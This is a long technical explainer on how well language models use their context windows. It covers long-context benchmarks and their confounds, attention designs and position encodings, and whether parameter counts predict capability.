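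In one of their examples, the problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With nothing between the problem and the question, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces between them, it copied out all the conditions correctly and worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that it could not find x3 because it had no value for x2.

Why length should do this is unsettled. A natural guess is dilution. The weights that a model assigns to the tokens in its window add up to a fixed total, so more irrelevant tokens may leave less weight for the relevant ones. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, write down the simplest version of this idea. If the relevant passage has s tokens, the input has L, and attention spreads evenly, then the passage's expected share is

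share ≈ s ÷ L

If a question requires k separate facts, the model must select the relevant passage for each one, so its chance of success is roughly proportional to (s ÷ L)^k, where s is the length of a relevant passage and L is the length of the input. For a 256-token passage in a 2,048-token input, this factor is 1/8 for one fact and 1/64 for two.

Their measurements fit the direction of this prediction but not its size. As the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's score fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with an answer in a single passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that combine facts from several. The second drop is large for an input that fills only about 0.2% of a million-token window. However, Dhara and Sheth preserved only the 256 tokens around the answer, so some of the evidence for questions that combine several passages may have been missing from the start.

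Du and colleagues' other experiments suggest that dilution is not the whole explanation. In one, they masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. This removed the dilution, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount. In another, they removed the distance between the evidence and the question by placing the evidence just before it, and accuracy still dropped. In both experiments the question came thousands of positions into the input, so the cause may involve how models represent position. Some attention designs, such as sliding windows and sparse attention, also limit which tokens a model can attend to.

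Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in between, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 point on MMLU and nothing on the sums, and Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics. Claude 3.5 did about as well as GPT-4o on the mathematics but fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 may have answered in a form the grader didn't accept, as Yi-34B-Chat did on GPQA Diamond, or declined to answer, as Claude 2.1 did on the needle test. In either case, the experiment would have measured something besides the model's ability to use a long context.

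Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which GPT-4o first recited the relevant evidence, then answered from a new, short prompt containing only that evidence. This raised its RULER scores by up to 4%. The gain is small because GPT-4o was already doing well, but it supports the idea that the model could retrieve the evidence and that the length of the input hurt its performance.

### Scores near one million tokens in 2026

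The most quoted long-context test for current models is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). According to Mai and Attia, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. At the end it must reproduce one of those poems, say the second, after a prescribed string of characters. Software measures how closely the reply matches the original, and a reply without the string scores zero. The eight-needle version contains eight identical requests. All eight poems are about tapirs, so the model can't find the second by matching words and has to work out their order.

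The score measures similarity, so a model that reproduces the wrong poem may still earn some credit. A score of 25% therefore does not mean that the model was right a quarter of the time.

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, compares models that all had windows of one million tokens and finds very different scores. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context* relays results that Anthropic published at about the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds two newer models. On the eight-needle test in its second version, MRCR v2, the results were:

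| Model | Score | Input length | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 1M | AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 1M | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 512K–1M | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% | 1M | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 512K–1M | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 1M | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 512K–1M | OpenAI |

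Differences in input length confound the comparison in the third column. A score for inputs between 512,000 and one million tokens includes many inputs well short of a million, and shorter inputs are usually easier. AI Insight Log lists GPT-5.4's 36.6% as a score at one million tokens, while *Long Context Benchmarks* lists it as a score for the whole range. If the score is for the whole range, GPT-5.4 trailed Opus 4.6 by at least as much as the table suggests, and part of Astra's lead over Opus may come from easier inputs. Sources also disagree on the score for Opus, which *Long Context Benchmarks* lists as 76%.

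Comparisons within one company are safer. In the same range of lengths, OpenAI's models went from 36.6% in March to 96.3% in September. Sol's score fell 18 points from the 256,000 to 512,000 token range to the range above it, while Astra's fell fewer than 4 points from a perfect score. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the persistent problems with long inputs. That seems right for this model on this kind of search. Astra's effective length would be at or near the full million tokens at any threshold RULER's designers might have considered.

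Progress has been less even elsewhere. CodingFleet's *Context Window Lie* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% on MRCR v2 at one million tokens, less than half its predecessor's score. If that second-hand figure is correct, a buyer could have upgraded, kept the same window and got much worse retrieval.

A curve can also look flat because it ends early. GPT-5.2 seemed nearly perfect on this kind of test, but its scores stopped at 256,000 tokens, the limit of its window. *Long Context Benchmarks* notes that the decline beyond 256,000 tokens became visible when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million. Comparing the two models by their worst published scores would penalise GPT-5.4 for accepting inputs too long for GPT-5.2.

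Tests that require reasoning over the whole input still show a gap. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between points in a network. In the easier version, Parents, the model must name every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder version, breadth-first search, it must follow links outward from a starting point for several steps. Agentpedia relays results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, scored by a measure that penalises both missing and wrong points. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents at one million tokens, so it could evidently find individual links across the whole window but did worse when it had to chain them.

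No published MRCR comparison settles which of the two leading companies is ahead. OpenAI's announcement gives MRCR scores for its own two models but leaves Claude and Gemini blank. The long-context section of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 consists of a single programming benchmark, ProgramBench. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a one-million-token window for Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, but that is only a nominal specification.

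Independent testing doesn't show whether models can use their full context windows. Mai and Attia's leaderboard tested ten earlier models on the same five tasks, which makes the comparison fair, but it limited inputs to 128,000 tokens so that every model could take them. The models' windows ranged from 300,000 to 10 million tokens. For the largest, the test covered less than 2% of the advertised window.

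### Exact lookup through almost the whole window

Some evidence suggests that a model can use nearly all of its window, and it is stronger than a perfect score on the usual needle-in-a-haystack test. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 10 and 7,000 facts about how strongly particular drugs inhibit particular proteins. Many were designed to be easily confused, such as two entries for the same drug that differed in the protein and the number. They asked for individual values and accepted only exact answers. Claude answered every question correctly, even at 7,000 facts, which took up 194,984 tokens, or 97.5% of its 200,000-token window.

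Zahn and Chana had expected accuracy to decline, and their paper promotes an external store of facts as an alternative to keeping them in the window. The window's perfect score is more believable because it went against their interest. The limit they did find was the nominal one, at 8,000 facts, when the input no longer fitted and the request failed. A working system would then have to drop or summarise some of the input, a process called compaction.

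The result doesn't hold for every model, because GPT-4o fell to 0% at 3,000 facts in all five runs. At the roughly 27 tokens per fact that Zahn and Chana measured for Claude, 3,000 facts come to about 81,000 tokens, well inside GPT-4o's 128,000-token window. The result also doesn't hold for every task. When questions required combining several facts, accuracy was 31.6% with the facts in the prompt and 78.9% with the external store.

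Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has the lowest score in the MRCR table. The two results are compatible because MRCR used inputs about five times as long and a different kind of task. Each drug fact has a unique combination of names, which the question repeats, so only one place in the text fits, whereas in MRCR eight poems about tapirs fit the request equally well apart from their order. Zahn and Chana make a similar point about earlier studies in which models missed information in the middle of a long input (the "lost in the middle" effect). Those studies used prose passages, and facts with unique labels may be much easier to retrieve.

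### Equal windows hold unequal amounts of text

All these lengths are in tokens, and the differences in how models split text can be much larger than in the earlier example of the contracts. In Kim and colleagues' multilingual version of RULER, the same Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold three copies of it with Gemini's tokenizer but only one with Qwen's. The difference is usually smaller in English. Some chat products also offer less than the model's full window.

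Testers can either give every model the same text, in which case some models process far more tokens than others, or give every model the same number of tokens, in which case some see more text. Kim and colleagues used equal token counts for their main results to isolate the effect of length on the model. The ranking of the models did not change much when they used identical text instead. The identical-text comparison is more useful to a buyer with a fixed set of documents.

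Mai and Attia used a third method, counting words separated by spaces instead of any model's tokens. At The Decoder's rate of 150,000 words to 200,000 tokens, their cap of 128,000 words corresponds to about 170,000 tokens of English. Scores at 128K on their leaderboard and in RULER therefore come from inputs of noticeably different sizes.

How well a model uses its context window also depends on the language of the text. Across the models Kim and colleagues tested, the gap in basic needle accuracy between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. Polish scored highest on long inputs, and English came sixth of 26 languages. An effective length measured in English may be far too high for Swahili.

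### One number or one per task

A model's effective context length depends on the task. The GraphWalks results for Mythos 5 show this with a single model and a single kind of input. With RULER's threshold of 85.6 as the passing score, the model's effective length is at least one million tokens on Parents. On breadth-first search, it is somewhere between 256,000 tokens, where the model passes, and one million, where it fails. If the threshold is raised to 95, the model also fails breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens but still passes Parents at one million.

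In Kim and colleagues' hardest word-counting task, the model must name the ten most common words in a list where those words appear 20 times each and all the others 10 times. No model they tested scored above 1%, although most were nearly perfect on the basic English needle test. At any sensible threshold, these models have no effective length for the task, because they could not do it even on short inputs.

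A single figure averaged over many tasks has some use for screening. Buyers could correctly rule out LWM from its RULER average, which fell short of the threshold at 4,000 tokens although the model claimed a million. But the average works best for models that are poor at everything. Good models fail on different tasks at different lengths, and the average hides these differences, which a buyer would want to know. Zahn and Chana's result for Claude is somewhat reassuring for someone who needs to look up part numbers in a 200,000-token catalogue, but not for someone who needs to reconcile every clause of a contract of the same length. The second buyer would do better to test the model on a few contracts whose contradictions they already know.

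## How attention designs limit what a model reads in its window

Two models with the same advertised window can read the same text differently. The window limits how many tokens the model accepts, but the attention design determines which of them each part of the model can use directly, and training determines how well the model handles the distances between them. Several open-weight models from 2026 save computation by giving most of their layers only partial access to the text. In small controlled tests, good mixtures of attention designs match full attention on short texts, but there is much less evidence that they do so at the lengths developers advertise.

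### Full attention and its costs

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. With full attention, every token can draw directly on every earlier token in every layer, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A million tokens make about 500 billion pairs of tokens per layer.

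The other cost is memory. For each earlier token, every layer stores a key, which the model compares with the current token to set the attention weight, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. This store, the KV cache, saves the model from reprocessing the whole text every time it adds a token. Its size is:

cache = 2 × layers × tokens × heads × head size × bytes per number

For each token, a model caches keys and values in every layer. Each layer keeps several sets of them side by side, called heads, and the head size is the length of each vector. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model from the French company Mistral AI with 32 layers, 8 of these heads per layer and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, where the first 2 counts keys and values. With full attention, a text of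 131,072 tokens would need a cache of about 17 GB, more than the model's 7 billion parameters take up, and each user's session would need its own cache.

### Sliding windows and how far information travels

Mistral 7B avoids this growth in memory use with sliding-window attention, in which each token draws directly on only the most recent 4,096 tokens. The cache stays at about half a gigabyte however long the text gets. The explainer *sliding window attention* points out that this reduction in memory depends on the software, because a server can restrict attention to the window and still keep the whole cache.

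Older text can reach a token only by relay. In one layer, a token picks up information from up to 4,096 tokens back, and in the next layer a later token picks it up from there. Each layer adds up to one window of reach:

32 layers × 4,096 tokens = 131,072 tokens

Jiang and colleagues call the model's reach of 131,072 tokens a "theoretical attention span", but their table of specifications gives its context length as 8,192 tokens. The larger figure means only that information from that far back can reach the current token through successive layers.

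*LT2* (2026), a paper on models that run the same layers several times, estimates how much information survives the trip. The argument also appears in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*. Each layer adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector, so most of the old vector carries over. A simple model of this is:

new vector = α × old vector + (1 − α) × average over the window

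In trained models, α is typically between 0.9 and 0.99. If it is 0.95, each hop passes on 5% of the signal, and two hops pass on 0.25%. The signal from a token at the far end of Mistral's reach takes 32 hops, which leaves 0.05³², or about 2 × 10⁻⁴², of the original. By this estimate, influence falls to 1% at about one and a half windows, or 6,300 tokens for Mistral, and adding layers doesn't extend that distance.

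The estimate is somewhat too pessimistic because it follows a single route. A hop can happen in any of the 32 layers, so there are many routes, and more layers add more. Adding up all the routes under the same assumptions puts about 99% of the influence on a token within the latest three windows, or roughly 12,000 tokens. This is still less than a tenth of the theoretical reach.

Both figures assume that attention spreads evenly over the window, but a trained model can concentrate on one important token and relay it. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested whether models do this in *Thinking Outside the Box*. They put a secret code in a text, kept only the latest 512 tokens in the cache, and had the model choose among four possible codes. When the code lay ten tokens outside the window, Mistral 7B chose correctly on 89% of trials and Meta's Muse Glimmer on 96%, while two Qwen2.5 models did little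 better than the 25% expected from guessing. In a harder version, at least 512 tokens separated the code from the instruction that identified it, and the code lay 32 to 256 tokens outside the window. Glimmer's accuracy fell to 62.9% and Mistral's to 39.9%.

A model can therefore sometimes use a fact that has left its window, but not reliably, even at short distances. Mistral and Glimmer were both designed with sliding windows and may have learned to relay information as a result, although they differ from the Qwen models in many other ways. Sliding windows should most impair exact lookups of old details, such as a definition on the first page of a contract, and should have much less effect on continuing a story in the same style. Mistral AI dropped the sliding window when it extended the chat version of Mistral to 32,000 tokens, according to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs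 performances?* (2024).

Imposing a window on a model that was trained without one can do more damage. Attention weights must add up to one, so models learn to put the weight they don't need on the first few tokens of the text. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) calls the result "catastrophic" when the window moves past these tokens. The usual remedy is to keep the first four tokens in the cache permanently.

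### Local layers with a few global ones

Most current designs that use sliding windows combine them with some layers of full attention. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a repeating pattern of five local layers, each with a 1,024-token window, followed by one global layer. At 131,072 tokens, the number of token entries in the cache for each group of six layers is:

all six global: 6 × 131,072 = 786,432

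five local, one global: 5 × 1,024 + 131,072 = 136,192

The second figure is about 17% of the first. The single global layer accounts for 96% of the second figure, so shrinking the local windows further would save almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that every layer stores the same amount per token. Gemma 4 31B keeps the pattern, with 50 local and 10 global layers, but the dimensions in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) imply that its global layers store half as much per token as its local ones. Its cache would be about 9% as large as the cache of a model with 60 global layers that each stored as much per token as a local one.

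In this design, a token has direct access to the whole text, but only in the global layers. A single lookup needs only one of them, so it should work well. A chain of lookups is harder, such as when clause 4 refers to schedule B, which refers to a definition 80,000 tokens earlier. Each lookup has to finish before the next can start, and each needs a global layer. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, because every new token passes through all the layers again.

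Chunked attention cuts the text into fixed blocks and lets a token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. Meta's Llama 4 Scout uses blocks of 8,192 tokens in three of every four layers. A sliding window always gives a token direct access to the words just before it, but the first token of a block can reach the previous word only through a global layer. Stacking more chunked layers doesn't help, because none of them crosses the boundary. A sentence or table that straddles two blocks should be harder to read than the same passage inside one.

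### Searching everything and reading a little

In sparse attention, each token reads only a small selection of the text, which can come from anywhere in it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on two models with one-million-token windows, describes two kinds of layer. Compressed Sparse Attention merges neighbouring tokens into single cache entries, scores the entries with a small network called an indexer, and reads only the highest-scoring ones. Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. LMSYS (2026) gives the compression ratios as 4 to 1 and 128 to 1, respectively, and says that every layer also has a sliding window for recent text.

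In the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 read the 128-to-1 cache, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). With a million tokens in the window, each selecting layer chooses from about 250,000 entries. The 512 it reads represent about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the text. Each layer that uses the 128-to-1 cache reads about 7,800 entries, and each entry blends 128 tokens, about a paragraph of text.

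This design works well for looking up one fact, as long as the indexer gives the right entry a high score. It is poorly suited to counting every mention of a company in a million tokens, because the mentions may need far more than 512 entries, and a blend of 128 tokens may not preserve how often a name occurred. A model can do better by working through the text in steps, since entries are selected separately for each new token.

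The design is appealing because it saves computation and memory. At one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much cache. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at roughly 2% of what a common full-attention design with eight key-value heads would need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that takes this approach further, with two sliding-window layers and 38 layers of a newer compressed sparse attention.

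### Layers that keep only a summary

Linear attention and related recurrent layers don't store earlier tokens individually. They maintain a state of fixed size and update it as each token arrives:

new state = decay × old state + contribution of the new token

With linear layers, memory stays constant and computation grows only in proportion to length. But each token has direct access only to the state, where thousands of earlier tokens share the same limited space. The state may keep the gist of a long conversation but lose a detail such as an invoice number. *LT2* compared models of 1.3 billion parameters on extracting details from documents. One with full attention scored 58.4 and one with only linear layers scored 28.3, even though the texts were just 2,048 tokens long.

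Developers therefore usually mix these layers with others. Kimi, a design from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has three linear layers for each global one, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The balance between layers can matter more than the size of any one of them. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* reports that larger windows did not improve long-context performance in a hybrid of recurrent layers and sliding windows. With short windows, the model had to rely on its recurrent layers for older text, and they learned to remember it better.

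### Distances that training rarely covers

Direct access is of little use if the model hasn't learned to handle the distance. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so most models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vectors by angles that depend on its position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. A model trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens wasn't trained on the rotations for a distance of 100,000.

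Developers extend the range by stretching the encoding. One method divides every position by a constant. If the constant is 8, a distance of 80,000 tokens produces the rotation that 10,000 produced before. This also moves neighbouring tokens closer together, so the model usually needs some further training. Another method slows the rotations down. Gemma 3's developers used both. They trained on 32,000-token sequences, then stretched the global layers to 128,000 near the end of pre-training. The local layers needed no change because they never span more than 1,024 tokens. The models worked at 128,000 but "rapidly degrade" beyond it, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*.

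Long distances can work poorly even within the training length. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, attribute this to how rarely they occur. In a sequence of L tokens, the number of pairs at distance i is:

pairs = L − i

A 2,048-token sequence has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair 2,047 tokens apart. Short documents make long distances even rarer. In one widely used training dataset, less than 5% of token pairs were 1,536 or more tokens apart.

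An and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, one on 2,048-token sequences and the other on sequences twice as long. The second could retrieve facts across 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the first needed about a trillion. But whenever the two had the same effective length, they had been trained on that distance about equally often. This suggests that how often a model is trained on a given distance matters more than the maximum sequence length in training.

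They then changed the positions in existing models without retraining. Their method replaces the longest distances, which are the rarest in training, with shorter ones that were common in training, while leaving nearby tokens almost unaffected. In a 128,000-token window, a token 100,000 positions back gets the rotation for a distance of roughly 56,000. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6. Because the parameters stayed the same, these gains are strong evidence that unfamiliar distances had been limiting the models' performance. But they aren't the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3 points and hardly improved on the tasks that require counting words.

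### Competition for attention

Even a token at a familiar distance has to compete with the rest of the text. The weight on a relevant token with score s is:

weight = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + the sum of e^score over all the other tokens)

A few irrelevant tokens with scores close to s can take most of the weight, while a thousand with low scores add little to the sum. Liu measured this in five open-weight models of up to 3 billion parameters (*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, November 2026). Each text included a sentence giving the secret code for something, such as the river, and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the text's length and the sentence's position fixed and varied the surrounding text.

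With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences about other codes, its accuracy fell to 11 to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across the five models, the attention weight on the right sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how badly they did, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%.

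The drop in accuracy exaggerates the models' weakness. Nearly all the loss came from sentences that gave the same river a different code, and a perfect reader could not have known which code was meant. At 32,000 tokens, the texts contained about 50 of these contradicting sentences on average, so a perfect reader would give the intended code a probability of about 1 in 51. In the typical trial, the model's probability for that code fell by a factor of about 117, only about twice the drop that the ambiguity alone would cause. In short texts without contradictions, accuracy stayed at 97% or above even though many of the sentences had the same form.

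Liu also revisited the experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the irrelevant tokens from the model and still found a drop in performance, which they took as evidence that length alone reduces performance. When Liu also hid the filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points of accuracy at 32,000 tokens, but it lost none when it could attend to the same filler. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap that hiding the tokens leaves in the positions, because such gaps did not occur in the model's training.

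This weakens Du and colleagues' conclusion more for retrieval than for reasoning. On the MMLU exam questions, padding the text with blank space to 4,096 tokens lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, although blank space doesn't compete with the text for attention. Liu also never altered the attention weights directly, so the study doesn't show that low weight caused the errors. All the retrieval results come from one artificial task.

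### Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens

A model's nominal window can be far longer than any sequence it was trained on. When Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, it advertised a window of 10 million tokens, about 39 times the length of the longest training sequences, which were 256,000 tokens.

Meta's design addresses the problem of unfamiliar distances. The chunked layers use rotary positions, but tokens in a block are at most 8,191 positions apart, so these layers never process a distance outside their training. The global layers have no position encoding, so none has to be extended for longer inputs. This is why the model can accept 10 million tokens without the position failures that Gemma 3 shows beyond 128,000.

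Tokens still compete for attention. If 39 times as many tokens compete with a relevant one, and their scores are otherwise similar, its score must rise by ln 39, or about 3.7, to keep the same share of attention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) calls this crowding and lists it, along with under-trained positions, among the reasons that models use less context than they accept. Meta's remedy was to sharpen the attention scores as the text gets longer. That can restore the weight on a token that already stands out, but it can't help the model decide between two passages that look equally relevant.

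Meta supported the claim with a needle test and with measurements of how well the model predicted the next token across 10 million tokens of code. A needle test needs only one lookup, which a single global layer can provide, and predicting code depends mostly on the lines just before. Neither result shows whether Scout can combine evidence from distant parts of a text. An and colleagues cite RULER's results as evidence that most open-weight models had effective lengths below half their training length. Half of Scout's training length is 128,000 tokens, little more than 1% of the advertised window. That is a more cautious starting point than 10 million, though it isn't a measurement of Scout, whose design differs from those models'.

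A full window also takes a lot of memory. Scout has 12 global layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, so at two bytes per number the cache for one session would take about 490 GB. That is more than twice the memory needed for the model's 109 billion parameters, so providers have good reason to offer a much shorter window.

### Whether mixed designs match full attention

Developers of mixed designs reply that partial access does little harm, because training teaches the model to route information through the layers with full access. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* offers some evidence for this: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, hardly changed as the ratio of local to global layers varied from 1:1 to 7:1. But perplexity is an average over all tokens, and recent text is enough to predict most of them. A model could lose the ability to find a clause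 100,000 tokens back with almost no effect on the average.

*LT2* provides a better test because it includes retrieval tests and trains every model on the same data. The models below have about 1.3 billion parameters and run their stack of layers four times. They were trained for this comparison on 2,048-token texts. The reading score is the average of six tests, and the last two columns give accuracy on the hardest needle test.

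| Layers | Reading, 2,048 tokens | Needle, 2,048 tokens | Needle, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Linear | 37.5 | 71.0 | 35.8 |
| Linear and sparse | 48.1 | 99.6 | 60.3 |
| Linear and full | 49.3 | 99.8 | 63.7 |

At the training length, the mixture of linear and full attention matches full attention, and a mixture with no full-attention layers comes within a point of it on reading. Purely linear layers do much worse. At twice the training length, both mixtures still find the needle more than half the time but full attention fails completely, so full access in every layer evidently doesn't protect a model against distances it didn't see in training.

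These results make it hard to argue that partial access must harm a model. But they come from small models and short texts, and half the layers in the best mixture had full attention, compared with a quarter in Kimi and a sixth in Gemma. Having too few full-attention layers might only hurt a model on longer texts with more to look up.

At full scale, *DeepSeek-V4* reports better results than Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks with a million tokens. A heavily compressed design can therefore compete with a leading model at that length. It is still unclear how much the compression hurts performance, because DeepSeek also changed the training data, the training method and the connections between layers. Measuring this would require training a second model of the same size on the same data with full attention at a million tokens, which takes the large amount of computation that these designs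 are meant to avoid.

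## What parameter counts and training compute say about capability

Parameter count predicts capability fairly well among models that come from the same developer and date and differ mainly in size. It is a poor guide to reasoning or programming ability across developers or years, though it still predicts how many questions about obscure facts a model can answer. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the other common measure of size. It has much the same weakness, but the consequences are larger because several laws use it to decide which models are subject to legal requirements.

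### Why larger models used to be better

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Its average error is the pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity. Between 2020 and 2022 researchers fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to how the loss falls as models grow. A common form is:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The first fraction is the loss added by a small model, and the second is the loss added by too little training text. When developers used similar text, and roughly similar amounts of it for a given model size, a larger N meant a lower loss, which usually meant better test scores.

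The same formula shows how a smaller model can match a larger one. Suppose the two fractions are 0.08 and 0.16 for a large model. A model a ninth of its size, trained on ten times as much text, might have fractions of 0.17 and 0.08. The totals are 0.24 and 0.25, so the two models predict text about equally well. Developers have a good reason to choose the smaller one, since they pay for training once but pay for running the model every time somebody uses it. Extra text can improve the smaller model only so far, because it does not reduce the 0.17.

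Better data changes the constants. If a developer removes spam and duplicate pages and adds more worked solutions, a model of the same size can learn more from the same number of tokens. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, can teach the small model even more per token, because the larger model can supply a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary text shows only which one came next. Google trained its Gemma 3 models this way. The small model's parameter count doesn't indicate the size of the larger model.

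### Gains that leave the size unchanged

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Reasoning models learn at this stage to work through a problem at length before answering. None of this adds parameters, and it doesn't show up in the pretraining loss either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic had just released, makes it possible to compare the two for several OpenAI models. The loss comes from OpenAI's measurements, and the capability score from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

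| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest chat model at its release, has by far the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models on the index. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

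Epoch AI also finds the break in the wider trend. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) sees another possible break in late 2025, when models became much better agents, and judges that neither break had anything to do with model size.

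### Total and active parameters

Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In an ordinary, or dense, model every token passes through all the parameters. An MoE model replaces some of its largest components with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Raschka gives the calculation in a form that amounts to this:

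output = sum over the chosen experts of (router weight × expert's output)

The router selects experts separately for each token, so two words in one sentence may go through different experts, and a long text will use far more of the model than any one token does. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion (3.2%) are active for each token.

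The active parameter count determines most of the arithmetic for each token, while the total count determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be the next one used. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) explains that the hardware also has to move the experts' parameters between two kinds of memory, which can slow the model down even when there is little arithmetic to do. Epoch AI concludes that an MoE model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total count but more expensive than one with the same active count.

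It is much less clear whether total or active parameters are the better guide to capability. According to *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), earlier studies disagree on much but agree that total parameters "and/or" active parameters matter most. That wording leaves open whether one count or both matter, which is important when comparing Kimi with a dense model because Kimi's two counts differ by a factor of 31.

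### Is Kimi K2 Thinking worth 179 billion dense parameters?

A folk rule among users of open-weight models settles the question by taking the geometric mean of the two counts. For Kimi K2 Thinking it gives:

√(1,000 billion × 32 billion) ≈ 179 billion

Under the geometric mean rule, Kimi should perform about as well as a dense model of 179 billion parameters. The rule sensibly gives a result between the active and total counts, and gives a dense model its own size. But so does any formula of the form totalᵖ × active¹⁻ᵖ with p between 0 and 1, and the geometric mean is the case where p is 0.5. Kimi would be equivalent to a dense model of 90 billion parameters with p at 0.3 and 356 billion with p at 0.7, and it takes experiments to choose between these values.

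The direct experiment would be to train a dense model of 179 billion parameters on Kimi's data with Kimi's methods, but this would be very expensive. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to measure how much computation an MoE design saves over an equivalent dense one. They varied the proportion of experts in use and how finely the experts are divided, which the folk square-root rule ignores. They called predicting an MoE model's capacity "an unresolved problem", which suggests that researchers in the field do not trust the rule.

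*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found, in more than 280 experiments, that MoE models can make better use of a fixed amount of memory than dense ones. This conflicts with the rule, under which an MoE model is always weaker than a dense model with the same total parameter count because its active count is lower. One likely reason is the amount of training, which the rule does not include. An MoE model needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model with the same total, so it can train on more tokens with the same training budget.

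*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models' factual knowledge. Li wrote 1,400 questions, from easy to extremely obscure, and used the 1,311 that passed a check for ambiguous names. Many were about when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Among 41 open-weight MoE models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%.

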